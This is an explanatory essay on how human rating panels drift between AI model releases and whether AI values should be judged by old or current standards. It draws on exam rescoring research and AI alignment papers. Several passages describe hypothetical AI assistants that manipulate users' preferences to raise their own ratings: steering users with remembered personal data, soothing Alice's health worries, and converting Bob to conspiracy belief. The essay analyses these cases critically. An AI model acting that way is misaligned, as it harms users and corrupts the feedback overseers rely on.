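The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tracks American students' achievement over the years, so it has the developer's problem on a large scale. Some of its questions ask for written answers, which different people score each time. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs the test, uses trend rescoring to check that scores from different years are comparable. According to NCES's *Scoring NAEP Science Assessments*, measuring long-term trends requires this check.

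The process has several steps:

1. NCES keeps the standard in writing. Once scorers have used a scoring guide in a full assessment, NCES rarely changes it.
2. When a question returns in a later year, new scorers practise on students' answers from earlier years and have to qualify on them.
3. Scorers work on one question at a time. While they do so, the scoring software presents a pool of answers that earlier scorers have already marked, according to NCES's *NAEP Scoring*.
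4. A second scorer also marks some of the current year's answers, 5 percent in large state samples and 25 percent in smaller national ones. This measures how well the current scorers agree among themselves.
5. Supervisors compare the old and new scores for the same answers, and investigate any question on which they differ too much.

For the comparison, NCES sets these targets:

| Points on the question | Agreement between years | Kappa |
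|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | Within 8 percent of the agreement among the earlier year's scorers | Above 0.7 |
| 4 to 6 | Within 10 percent of it | Above 0.6 |

The earlier scorers' agreement with one another is a sensible benchmark, because today's scorers are unlikely to match them more closely than they matched each other. For example, if the 2022 scorers agreed on 90 percent of the answers to a three-point question, scorers in 2026 should give the old score at least 82 percent of the time, assuming the 8 percent allowance means percentage points.

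These two targets would not catch every drift, because agreement and kappa measure how many scores changed but don't show whether the changes all went the same way. Suppose 300 old answers have scores of 1, 2 and 3 in equal numbers. The new scorers raise 27 of the 1s to 2 and 27 of the 2s to 3, and leave the other 246 unchanged. Agreement is 82 percent and kappa is 0.73, so the question passes both tests. But the average has risen by 0.18 points, which is 9 percent of the 1-to-3 scale and a larger share than the 0.6 points that the developer hoped to announce.

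Comparing average scores shows the direction of a change, so the scoring system also lets supervisors calculate a t statistic, which NCES's *t statistics* describes as a way to flag questions with inconsistent scoring. The statistic is the average change divided by its standard error, so a value far from zero is unlikely to result from noise alone.

If scoring has clearly changed, it may be too late to retrain the raters. Donoghue and Sgammato explain that the test's statisticians may then have to drop the question or treat its old and new versions as two different questions, which breaks the link between the years.

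Trend rescoring can span long gaps. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* covers answers that nine-year-olds gave on a 2012 reading test and that scorers marked again in 2020. But rescoring works only while the task and the scoring procedures stay the same. NCES has no cross-year results for the 2008 arts assessment, because scoring procedures had changed, or for the 2011 writing assessment, which students took on computers for the first time. A developer who rewrites the panel's instructions in 2026 would also be unable to compare the new ratings with those from 2024, unless some raters score the stored answers under both sets of instructions.

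### Choosing which old answers to repeat

A developer who can repeat only some of the stored answers may want to include many bad ones, because they are rare and matter most. But choosing them by their old scores can bias the estimate of drift, since some answers scored badly by chance and would tend to score better when rated again, even if the raters' standards hadn't changed.

Suppose a 2024 panel flagged 200 of 1,000 answers as harmful. An eighth of the answers really were harmful, and each verdict had a 10 percent chance of being a slip. In 2026 other raters with exactly the same standard and the same slip rate judge the answers again. The developer might give them all 1,000, or a balanced sample of 160 that the 2024 panel flagged and 160 that it did not:

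| 2024 verdict | All answers | Flagged in 2026 | Balanced sample | Flagged in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 110 | 160 | 88 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 90 | 160 | 18 |
| Total flagged, by year | 200 | 200 | 160 | 106 |

With all 1,000 answers, the number of flags stays at 200. In the balanced sample it falls from 160 to 106, so the panel seems to have become much more lenient although nobody's standard has changed. Many of the 200 original flags were slips, which a second rater usually does not repeat. In the full set, new slips in the large unflagged group make up for the lost flags, but the balanced sample contains too few unflagged answers to do so.

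Agreement between the old and new verdicts also falls, from 82 percent for all the answers to 72 percent for the balanced sample. A supervisor who expected agreement within 8 points of the earlier figure would flag raters who had not changed how they rate.

Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, showed that both the agreement rate and the t statistic can mislead in this way. The usual formulas treat the old scores as if they had turned up by chance, when the researchers fixed in advance how many of each to include. Reweighting the results corrects the averages. In the balanced sample, the 2026 raters flagged 55 percent of the previously flagged answers and 11.25 percent of the others. Weighting these rates by the true size of each group gives:

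share flagged in 2026 = 0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 11.25% = 20%

This matches the 2024 share, as it should. But Donoghue and colleagues warn that after reweighting, the t statistic may still not vary as ordinary significance tests assume, so the developer can trust the corrected 20 percent more than a p-value calculated from it.

Donoghue and Sgammato instead recommend a comparison that uses second scores from the original year. In this example, a second 2024 rater would also have flagged 55 percent of the answers that the first one flagged. If the 2026 raters flag 55 percent of them too, nothing has changed, however many such answers the sample contains. In their simulation of 78,750 combinations of conditions, the ordinary t-test raised far too many false alarms when the sample was balanced. Their comparison raised false alarms only about 1 to 2 percent of the time under every sampling plan and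 still detected most real shifts.

NAEP mixes balanced and proportional sampling, partly so that supervisors see enough answers with rare scores to find out what has gone wrong. A developer can do the same, but should have a second rater judge some answers in the first year, because in 2026 it will be too late to find out how well the 2024 raters agreed with one another on a particular kind of answer.

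### One repeated idea for 63 scientists

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), at Duke University, used a repeated item to correct a measured improvement in an AI system, much as the developer does. For *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, they asked 63 scientists to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round had six ideas written by a language model and one from a recently published paper in the scientist's area. The published idea was the anchor and appeared in both rounds. The researchers put all the ideas into the same format, shuffled them, and did not tell participants that one would be repeated.

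After the first round, the researchers adjusted an automatic judge to match the scientists' ratings and had it choose the six AI ideas for the second. On a scale from 0 to 10, the scientists rated the second round's AI ideas 0.29 points higher than the first round's, but they also rated the anchor 0.44 points higher than before. After subtracting each scientist's change on the anchor, the second round's AI ideas scored 0.16 points lower than the first round's, so the raw gain doesn't show that the adjusted judge chose better ideas.

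| | Change between rounds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated human idea | +0.44 | −0.12 to 1.01 |
| AI ideas, raw | +0.29 | |
| AI ideas, corrected | −0.16 | −0.77 to 0.45 |

Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that the gains disappeared once they accounted for drift. The corrected interval is consistent with either a gain or a loss, and it includes the full raw gain of 0.29. The interval for the anchor also includes zero, so the scientists may not have drifted at all. When Zhang and colleagues tried eight ways of handling outliers, the shift stayed between 0.31 and 0.48 points, but its statistical significance depended on the method.

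Most of the uncertainty comes from the correction. The intraclass correlation between a scientist's two ratings of the anchor was only 0.59, and a single person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident the change was real. Subtracting the difference between the two anchor ratings from each person's result removes any shared leniency but adds a lot of noise.

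The study is also a good test of the assumption that drift affects all material equally, because the anchor was written by people and the new ideas were written by a model. On average, 2.78 of the six AI ideas happened to appear in both rounds, so these were accidental anchors. For the remaining AI ideas, the raw gain was 0.57. If the overall gain of 0.29 is roughly a weighted average of the two groups, the repeated AI ideas must have changed by about zero:

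0.46 × 0 + 0.54 × 0.57 = 0.31

In that case the scientists had become more generous toward the published idea but not toward the AI ideas, and subtracting 0.44 would have erased a real improvement. The calculation is rough because the overlap differed from person to person. Still, a separate group of 24 researchers who rated all seven of their ideas twice raised their ratings by only 0.13 points on average (interval −0.24 to 0.51). A developer should therefore choose anchors that resemble the answers whose ratings it wants to correct.

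Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each of eight criteria, such as originality and clarity, contributed to the scientists' overall scores, and found no significant change in these weights. The scientists therefore seem to have kept their priorities, and any drift was probably recalibration. But three weeks is a short time for anyone's idea of good research to change, and a panel's priorities have longer to shift because its releases are two years apart.

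### How many raters and anchors it takes

The Duke results make it possible to estimate how large a panel has to be. The number of raters needed to detect a drift, if each rates one anchor twice, is approximately:

raters = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the change)² / (size of the drift)²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drift. Zhang and colleagues report that the average change on the anchor, 0.44 points, was 0.198 standard deviations, so the standard deviation was 0.44 / 0.198, or about 2.2 points. A developer who wants to detect a drift of 0.2, the size of the improvement left over in the opening example, needs about 970 raters. With 400 raters, the developer could reliably detect a drift no smaller than 0.31, which is half of the apparent improvement.

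These figures assume that the same people rate the anchor both times. If an entirely new panel rates it in 2026, differences between strict and lenient people no longer cancel, and each panel needs more than 2,300 people (970 divided by 1 − 0.59).

Giving every rater more anchors is much cheaper than hiring more raters. A person's change on one anchor has two parts, the shift in that person's standard and the noise in the two ratings. Averaging over several anchors reduces the noise but leaves the personal shift. How much it helps therefore depends on how differently people drift:

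| Anchors per rater | Raters needed if people drift alike (SD of shifts 0.3) | Raters needed if they drift differently (SD of shifts 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 970 |
| 3 | 330 | 450 |
| 7 | 150 | 310 |
| 20 | 70 | 230 |

The group of 24 who rated seven ideas twice fits the middle column. The width of their interval implies that people's average changes had a standard deviation of about 0.9, which would require about 150 raters. But 24 people are far too few to estimate the standard deviation reliably, and individual shifts probably vary more over two years than over a few weeks. A panel of 400 with seven anchors each would be large enough in either case.

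The developer also needs enough different anchors in total. Suppose all 400 raters get the same seven, and the true drift varies between answers with a standard deviation of 0.5. The choice of those seven answers adds a standard error of 0.5 / √7, or 0.19, which is almost as large as the drift the developer is looking for, and adding raters will not reduce it. If the developer instead draws each rater's seven anchors from a pool of 200 stored answers, each answer still gets 14 ratings and this error falls to 0.04.

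### Remembered anchors and dated ones

All of these calculations treat a repeated answer as new to the rater. A rater who recognizes it may repeat the old score to be consistent, which hides drift. The rater may also object less to a fault because it is familiar, as people did with repeated reports of wrongdoing, and so appear more lenient. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that familiarity had affected their result.

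The developer can measure the effect of memory by giving each rater two sets of stored answers, one that they rated in 2024 and one that only other members rated. If scores rise by 0.1 in the first set and 0.4 in the second, memory is probably keeping the first set's scores close to their 2024 values, and 0.4 is the better estimate of drift. Using only answers that are new to the rater avoids this problem but adds noise, because it compares scores from different people.

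Another reason to hide the anchors among new answers is that a panel that can spot them may apply its 2024 standard to them and a looser one to everything else. The classroom observers described earlier worked more carefully when they expected a check. Center for Assessment (2021) advises test makers to keep a repeated question at the same position in the test and to keep it secure between years. The developer should likewise avoid moving an answer from early in the 2024 session to the end of a tiring one in 2026. The developer should also keep the prompts behind the anchors secure, because if they leak into release B's training data, release B may answer those prompts unusually well, and comparing its answers with release A's will exaggerate the progress.

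Hiding the date of a text may not stop raters from responding to the style of its period. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied the phrase "rather than" in papers on language processing, where it was seven times as frequent in 2026 as in 2019. Two of the researchers labelled individual uses without knowing the year, and found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying but about one in ten of those from 2026. They seldom agreed on which ones, and they had started the project because the phrase already irritated them, so other readers might react less strongly.

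In that study the older text benefited. The opposite could happen with AI answers if release A relied on a stock phrase that raters have since grown tired of. They would mark down the anchors for the phrase, and the developer would conclude that the panel had become stricter in general. Adjusting release B's scores for that apparent strictness would make the new model look better than it is, because release B no longer uses the phrase. To measure the phrase's effect, the developer can remove it from some stored answers and have different members of the 2026 panel rate the two versions. The edited version cannot serve as an anchor because nobody rated it in 2024.

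### Anchors that miss new behaviour

Stored answers from release A can measure drift only in raters' judgments of behaviour that release A showed. Center for Assessment describes a similar weakness in school testing programmes that link two years through multiple-choice questions alone. Any change in how well students do on the written questions is then "equated out", so it has no effect on the measured change between years.

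Suppose release B remembers past conversations and sometimes uses what it knows about users to steer them, which release A could not do. Raters who have become used to such steering from other chatbots may now excuse it. Because no answer from release A contains it, the anchors could show zero drift even if the panel has become far more lenient about the most important new fault. If the developer had written a few dozen examples of such steering in 2024 and had the panel rate them, it would have had a baseline. Writing these examples requires guessing what future models will do, but they can at least cover faults that people already worry about.

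Otherwise, the developer can renew the anchors gradually. In 2026 it stores some of release B's answers with their ratings. The 2028 panel rates these along with a smaller set from release A, and the developer then adds some of release C's answers to the pool. Each panel therefore shares anchors with the previous one, and the pool includes answers from newer models.

The drawback is that errors accumulate along the chain. If the estimate of drift between two successive panels has a standard error of 0.1 and the errors are independent, the four links from 2024 to 2032 have a combined standard error of 0.1 × √4, or 0.2. If every link instead misses 0.1 points of leniency, perhaps because raters always recognize the anchors, the total error is 0.4. If some of release A's answers are kept in every round, the developer can check the chain against a direct comparison between 2024 and 2032. But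 raters will have seen these answers most often, and the answers will look the most dated, so the developer may want to hold some back unused until 2032.

Comparing the panel with a fixed key of expert scores does not avoid the problem, because experts' standards can change too. If the panel lowers an answer from 8 to 5 and the experts would now do the same, the panel still agrees with the experts and the key is out of date. An old key can still measure how far the panel has moved since 2024. To find out whether the panel has become less accurate, the developer needs the experts to rescore a sample of the key each time it makes the comparison, preferably without seeing their old scores.

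### Comparing old and new answers side by side

A developer can also ask raters to choose between an old answer and a new answer to the same prompt. In the kind of model used for essay scoring, severity then cancels out:

ln(chance of choosing B / chance of choosing A) = (quality of B − severity) − (quality of A − severity) = quality of B − quality of A

English exam boards have tested this method because they need an A grade to mean the same thing every year. Senior examiners traditionally compare new exam papers with a standard they remember. In *An investigation of standard maintaining in GCSE English using a rank-ordering method*, Gill, Bramley and Black (2007) instead gave seven examiners packs of ten papers, five from 2004 and five from 2005, with the marks removed. The examiners ranked each pack from best to worst. Each ranking yields 45 paired comparisons, but they are not independent,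 because misjudging one paper affects nine of them. Each paper appeared in several packs, so the researchers could place all the papers on a single scale. Most examiners saw a given paper only once or twice, which limited the effect of familiarity.

The resulting scale agreed closely with the papers' original marks. The grade boundaries it produced were a few marks lower than the exam board's, which Gill and colleagues attribute to the two decisions being based on different information. They also cite an earlier study of national tests for 14-year-olds, which used rankings to estimate that the 2004 test was about three marks easier than the 2003 test, compared with an official figure of two. Rankings can therefore recover a difference between years reasonably well, but all of these studies compared successive years, so the examiners' criteria had little time to change.

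The method's main limit is that raters' criteria can change. If raters start to penalize lecturing more, a panel that was once indifferent between two answers will prefer the one that lectures less. If release B lectures less than release A but is also less informative, the developer will then see an improvement that the 2024 panel's ratings would not have shown.

Repeating old pairs can expose drift. Suppose a 2024 panel compares pairs of answers from release A, and a 2026 panel compares the same pairs. Any shift in their choices beyond noise points to changed criteria. The developer should look at the direction of the shift as well as the number of choices that flip, because tired raters flip more choices too. If the share of raters who choose the less preachy answer rises from 50 to 65 percent across many pairs, the 2026 panel probably minds lecturing more than the 2024 panel did.

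Raters can also give scores while they look at several answers together. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, had professional translators score Japanese translations from 0 to 100 with between one and four on the screen:

| | One at a time | Three at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Time per passage | 77.8 seconds | 53.7 seconds |
| Average disagreement between translators | 20.0 points | 17.0 points |
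| Average disagreement with their own earlier score | 9.7 points | 10.5 points |

Seeing three translations on the same screen made translators work faster and agree more with each other, but it did not make each translator's own scores more consistent. A stronger translation on the screen lowered another translation's score by about 0.5 points out of 100, much less than better competitors lowered the scores of old synthetic voices.

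The layout as a whole had a larger effect. When translators saw two translations at a time instead of one, the average scores of all ten systems rose by 5 to 11 points. On a ten-point scale that would be 0.5 to 1.1 points, which could produce the developer's entire 0.6-point difference without any change in the model. Some of the increase may come from differences in which passages people saw under each layout. Even so, a developer who switches to side-by-side rating in 2026 should not compare the new scores with those from 2024, and should have part of the panel also rate the stored answers in the old layout.

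Results of side-by-side comparisons from different years also cannot simply be added together. Suppose the 2026 panel finds release B 0.2 points better than release A, and the 2028 panel finds release C 0.3 points better than release B. The total improvement may not be 0.5, because the 2026 panel never saw release C, and the 2028 panel, if its criteria have changed, might think release A was better than release B. To measure the whole change by one standard, the developer has to show the 2028 panel answers from releases A and C side by side.

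## Whether to judge AI values by old or current standards

Repeated items can show that a panel's judgments have changed, but not whether the old or new judgments are better. Keswani and colleagues saw people's moral preferences shift within days, and ask whether an AI should then follow the earlier preference, the later one, both or neither. They think an AI should adapt to a change with a legitimate cause, such as further thought, and ignore one with an arbitrary cause, such as tiredness.

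Suppose a user tells an AI assistant that they feel lonely, and it replies that it will always be there for them and never judge them. In 2023, 78 percent of a panel finds this reply acceptable, mostly because it is kind. In 2026, only 31 percent of the panel accepts the same reply. The members may have learned that such promises can draw people away from their friends, or picked up a fashionable worry about chatbots.

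### What the developer could publish

The developer can keep the 2023 panel's standard, follow the 2026 panel's, or report both:

| Position | Published result for this reply |
|---|---|
| Keep the first standard | Acceptable (78% approval) |
| Follow the current panel | Unacceptable (31% approval), replacing the 2023 result |
| Report both | Acceptable to the 2023 panel (78%) and unacceptable to the 2026 panel (31%), with each panel's reasons |

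The choice can also determine whether a new release counts as an improvement. Suppose the developer's models answer lonely users in only two ways:

| Reply | Approval, 2023 panel | Approval, 2026 panel | Share of 2023 release's replies | Share of 2026 release's replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises always to be there | 78% | 31% | 60% | 10% |
| Suggests contacting a friend | 70% | 82% | 40% | 90% |

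By the 2023 standard, approval falls from 74.8 percent for the old release to 70.8 percent for the new one, because the 2023 panel slightly preferred the promises. By the 2026 standard, approval rises from 51.4 to 76.9 percent. A developer who compares the old release's 2023 score with the new release's 2026 score would see a rise from 74.8 to 76.9 percent, which is not the change either panel found.

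### Keeping the first panel's standard

With a fixed standard, anyone can compare any two releases on one scale, and the developer cannot change the standard after seeing the results. A fixed standard also protects against gradual decline. If a panel has grown used to manipulative answers, its current ratings will not show the problem.

But the first panel may have been wrong. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants at the start and then optimizes for that. If Charlie initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them. Similarly, models trained to please the 2023 panel would keep making promises to lonely users after everyone had recognized the harm.

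A developer can keep an old standard and still change some of the verdicts reached under it. If the 2023 panel approved of the promise because its members thought it was harmless, good evidence of harm would count against the promise by their own criteria. The developer can make this correction only if it recorded the panel's reasons in 2023 as well as the scores.

Recorded reasons help less when the concepts have changed. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that "helpfulness" in a world full of AI-generated misinformation is a different concept from helpfulness in a world without it. Once millions of people write with AI, it also matters ethically whether a person or a model wrote a text. A panel from before that time may have had a clear idea of honesty but no view on whether an assistant should help someone pass off an AI-written condolence letter as their own.

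Examination researchers have argued for decades about what "the same standard" means when the curriculum changes. Newton, in *Examining standards over time*, calls some of society's demands on British exam results unrealistic. The government wanted to use pass rates to measure educational progress across decades, so it demanded that examiners apply precisely the same standard every year. But suppose an old mathematics exam tested logarithm tables and a new one tests statistics. Students from each period might fail the other period's exam even if neither group was worse at mathematics.

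One could try to link the years with a reference test. In a hypothetical example from an article published by SQA, the Scottish exam board, students who took their Highers (Scottish school exams) in 1986 and students today take the same test. If people who scored 72 percent on it tended to get an A in Higher Biology in 1986, people with that score should also tend to get an A now. This is much like using stored answers as anchors, and it has a similar weakness. Somebody has to choose the test's content, and a test that fits the 1986 syllabus will make today's biology students look weaker than they are.

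Expert judges face the same difficulty. *Comparability of national tests over time* cites a 1981 study in which Christie and Forrest had experts compare A-level standards over ten years. The comparison was harder because the criteria implicit in the exams had changed. Examiners also have to interpret old exam papers, so the papers do not fix the meaning of a standard. Gill and colleagues, quoting an earlier researcher, explain that examiners who look at papers from two years are comparing "two inferred standards". Likewise, a 2026 rater who tries to apply the 2023 panel's standard will apply a 2026 interpretation of it.

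*A guide to comparability terminology and methods* distinguishes the method of a comparison (the technique) from its definition (the rationale and purpose). Researchers can combine any definition with any method, but some combinations are invalid because the method does not address the definition. For example, stored answers are a valid method for measuring how far the 2026 panel has moved from the 2023 panel, but not for determining which panel understands loneliness better.

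### Following the current panel

Some exams are not designed to hold a standard constant. Cambridge Assessment cites STEP, a mathematics test for university admissions that ranks each year's applicants against one another. Its standard varies somewhat from year to year, so an applicant could not use a 2009 score to apply in 2011. If a developer judges AI values by the current panel's standard, its published scores will also go out of date, although today's panel can still compare two releases directly.

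The case for judging a new release by current standards is that it will affect today's users, and today's raters know more than earlier raters did about how chatbots affect people. The drawback is that the developer can never say it has reached its goal. A release that met the standard in 2023 may fail it in 2026 without having changed, and the developer cannot tell in advance what the 2029 panel will want.

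Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, turn this position into a training method. They start from direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. The standard version gives a judgment from years ago the same weight as one from yesterday. Son and colleagues attach a date to every judgment and discount the older ones:

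weight of a judgment = γ^(time steps between it and the newest judgments)

training loss = sum over all judgments of weight × −ln(probability the model gives to the person's choice)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In several experiments Son and colleagues set it to 0.95, which gives a judgment ten steps older than the newest ones 60 percent of their weight, and one 50 steps older 8 percent. If a developer treated each month as a step, a three-year-old judgment would have 16 percent of the weight of a new one. Given equal numbers of 2023 and 2026 judgments about the promise to a lonely user, the model would learn mainly from the disapproval in the 2026 judgments.

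Son and colleagues tested the method on simulated changes, not on people who had changed their minds. In one experiment, they shifted survey answers about global issues from American opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion over 100 time steps. Models trained in the standard way predicted the newest preferences correctly about 55 percent of the time, compared with more than 60 percent for models trained with the discount. In other experiments, an automatic scorer supplied the preferences, and the researchers switched to a different scorer partway through. When the switch came late and reversed most of the preferences, the discount improved accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. It did not reduce accuracy when preferences stayed the same.

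These results show that the method can keep up with a change in preferences, but not that the change was for the better. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the newest preferences. If the researchers had shifted opinion from German to American, the same scoring would have made American opinion the correct answer. Son and colleagues say openly that they chose to treat present preferences as the most important. Their mathematical guarantee assumes a known limit on how much preferences can change in total and enough judgments from every period, neither of which concerns whether people changed their preferences for good reasons.

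Keswani and colleagues therefore consider this kind of reweighting appropriate for legitimate changes, but recommend noise-tolerant methods when people are merely inconsistent. If the 2026 panel was tired, discounting older judgments would give the most weight to the least careful ones.

### When AI systems have shaped the panel's standard

Following current preferences is riskier when an AI can influence them. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The developer has trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health does this better than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

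To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend a standard model of decision-making so that the AI's actions can change the person's reward function, meaning how much the person values each outcome. In their simplest example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories and values being shown one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, who values each further one at +100. Over three steps, an AI that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them gets:

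−100 + 100 + 100 = +100

The AI does better by converting Bob than by leaving him alone, and its advantage grows with every further step.

Using Bob's original preferences protects him in this case. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the AI learns what he wants, an AI following the same rule will keep him a believer and pull him back if he later changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Retraining the AI on newer preferences may not help, because Bob will ask for more of the same.

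"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight rules for deciding which preferences count. Each rule can either encourage influence that people would not want or make the AI so cautious that it often does nothing. One rule uses the preferences people would have had without the AI. This avoids rewarding the AI for the changes it causes, but it also gives the AI no credit for helping people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone. Applying this rule to a rater panel in 2026 would require raters whose standards chatbots have not influenced, and even people who do not use chatbots now encounter their influence through others.

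Carroll and colleagues expect that their model could be extended to a group's changing preferences. Suppose a panel's judgments of the reply to the lonely user had moved the other way. The 2023 panel found the promise manipulative, but popular assistants then made it to millions of people, and by 2026 most raters found it normal. A developer who follows the current panel would get credit for accustoming the public to its own product, and each release would make raters more likely to approve the next. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) distinguishes satisfying a preference that an AI has induced from serving a commitment that a person holds with good information, endorses on reflection and can still revise.

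AI systems can also change people's standards for the better. In the original case, some raters may have turned against the promise because they watched a friend withdraw into conversations with a chatbot. Chatbots would have caused that change too, but by giving the raters evidence against chatbots. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. A developer who kept the 2023 standard forever would risk preventing a legitimate change.

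Developers cannot distinguish these cases from ratings alone. Carroll and colleagues show that a different story about the same mathematical example can make the AI's influence seem desirable. The developer has to find out how the change came about.

### Signs that a panel has learned something

New information is the easiest sign to test. The developer can recruit people who know little about dependence on chatbots and give a random half of them a short, balanced summary of the evidence. If approval of the promise falls toward 31 percent in that half and stays near 78 percent in the other, the information probably explains much of the panel's change. The developer still has to check that the information is true, because a false report could lower approval just as much. If researchers later retract the evidence, approval should recover among raters who hear about the retraction.

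Reflection is harder to recognize, because tired people and people who have worked out what they think can make the same choices, as in the kidney experiment. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend also asking people for their reasons, though people can invent reasons afterwards. A developer could also have raters judge the reply again when they are rested and have more time. A change due to tiredness should then largely disappear, while one due to reflection should last.

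A rater's later endorsement of the change does not distinguish Bob's case from Alice's, because both would give it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose judging an AI's influence partly by whether people endorse the outcome according to the preferences they end up with. They also want the influence to leave people's immediate wants and deeper values in reasonable harmony, keep their beliefs well grounded, and stay within limits that prevent manipulation. The developer can make endorsement more informative by first telling raters what may have changed them. A rater who learns that they stopped objecting to a promise after seeing it hundreds of times may want their old standard back.

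The developer should also consider whether the change in standards is independent of the system under evaluation. If approval of the promise has risen only among regular users of the developer's own assistant, the developer should suspect that the assistant caused it. Independence does not settle whether a change is legitimate, because an assistant may have corrected a false belief, and people can run misleading campaigns without one. It is most useful for deciding how much other evidence to demand. The developer should demand the most when the new standard favours the system that may have produced it. Even the stricter 2026 judgment deserves some suspicion, because it favours the new release. If that release has been telling users that promises of constant companionship are harmful, it may have helped to create the stricter standard.

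A change in raters' judgments is probably moral learning if it rests on true information, persists after rest and disclosure, and also appears among people who do not use the developer's models. It could still be a mistake, because people can reflect carefully on accurate facts and reach a bad conclusion. Keswani and colleagues' fourth option, that an AI should follow neither the old preference nor the new one, could therefore still be right.

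### Reporting both standards

Publishing results under both the old and current standards lets readers see how much the answer depends on the choice of standard. Baird, Cresswell and Newton (2000) reach a similar position on exams in *Would the real gold standard please step forward?*, concluding that adopting a single definition of examination standards would be undesirable in practice. Exam boards must then be ready to defend their standards against critics with conflicting definitions, so they need to be open about how they set them.

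Reporting scores by both standards also gives a developer more room to mislead. It could advertise the 25-point gain by the 2026 standard and leave the 4-point loss by the 2023 standard to an appendix. Each new panel will add another standard, and the developer must still decide which answers to reward in training. Before anyone rates the new release, a developer can limit selective reporting by announcing which standard it will use for each decision.

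For public claims of progress, the developer could adapt one of Carroll and colleagues' proposals, which permits an AI to influence someone only if every version of that person would consider the result at least as good as having the AI do nothing. The developer would then claim that a release is an improvement only when both the old and the new standard show one. In the example, only one standard does, so the developer could not make the claim. Kanwal and Tran object that the original rule is so conservative that it would often recommend inaction. The adapted rule has a similar drawback, since a single outdated standard could stop a developer from ever claiming credit for a real moral advance.

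That drawback is acceptable for an advertisement but too serious when deciding which release people should use. That decision affects today's users, so the developer should normally apply the current standard, unless there is good reason to think the panel has been misled or worn down. If the evidence that promises of constant companionship harm lonely people is sound, the developer should offer them the 2026 release and report publicly that the 2023 panel would have liked it slightly less.
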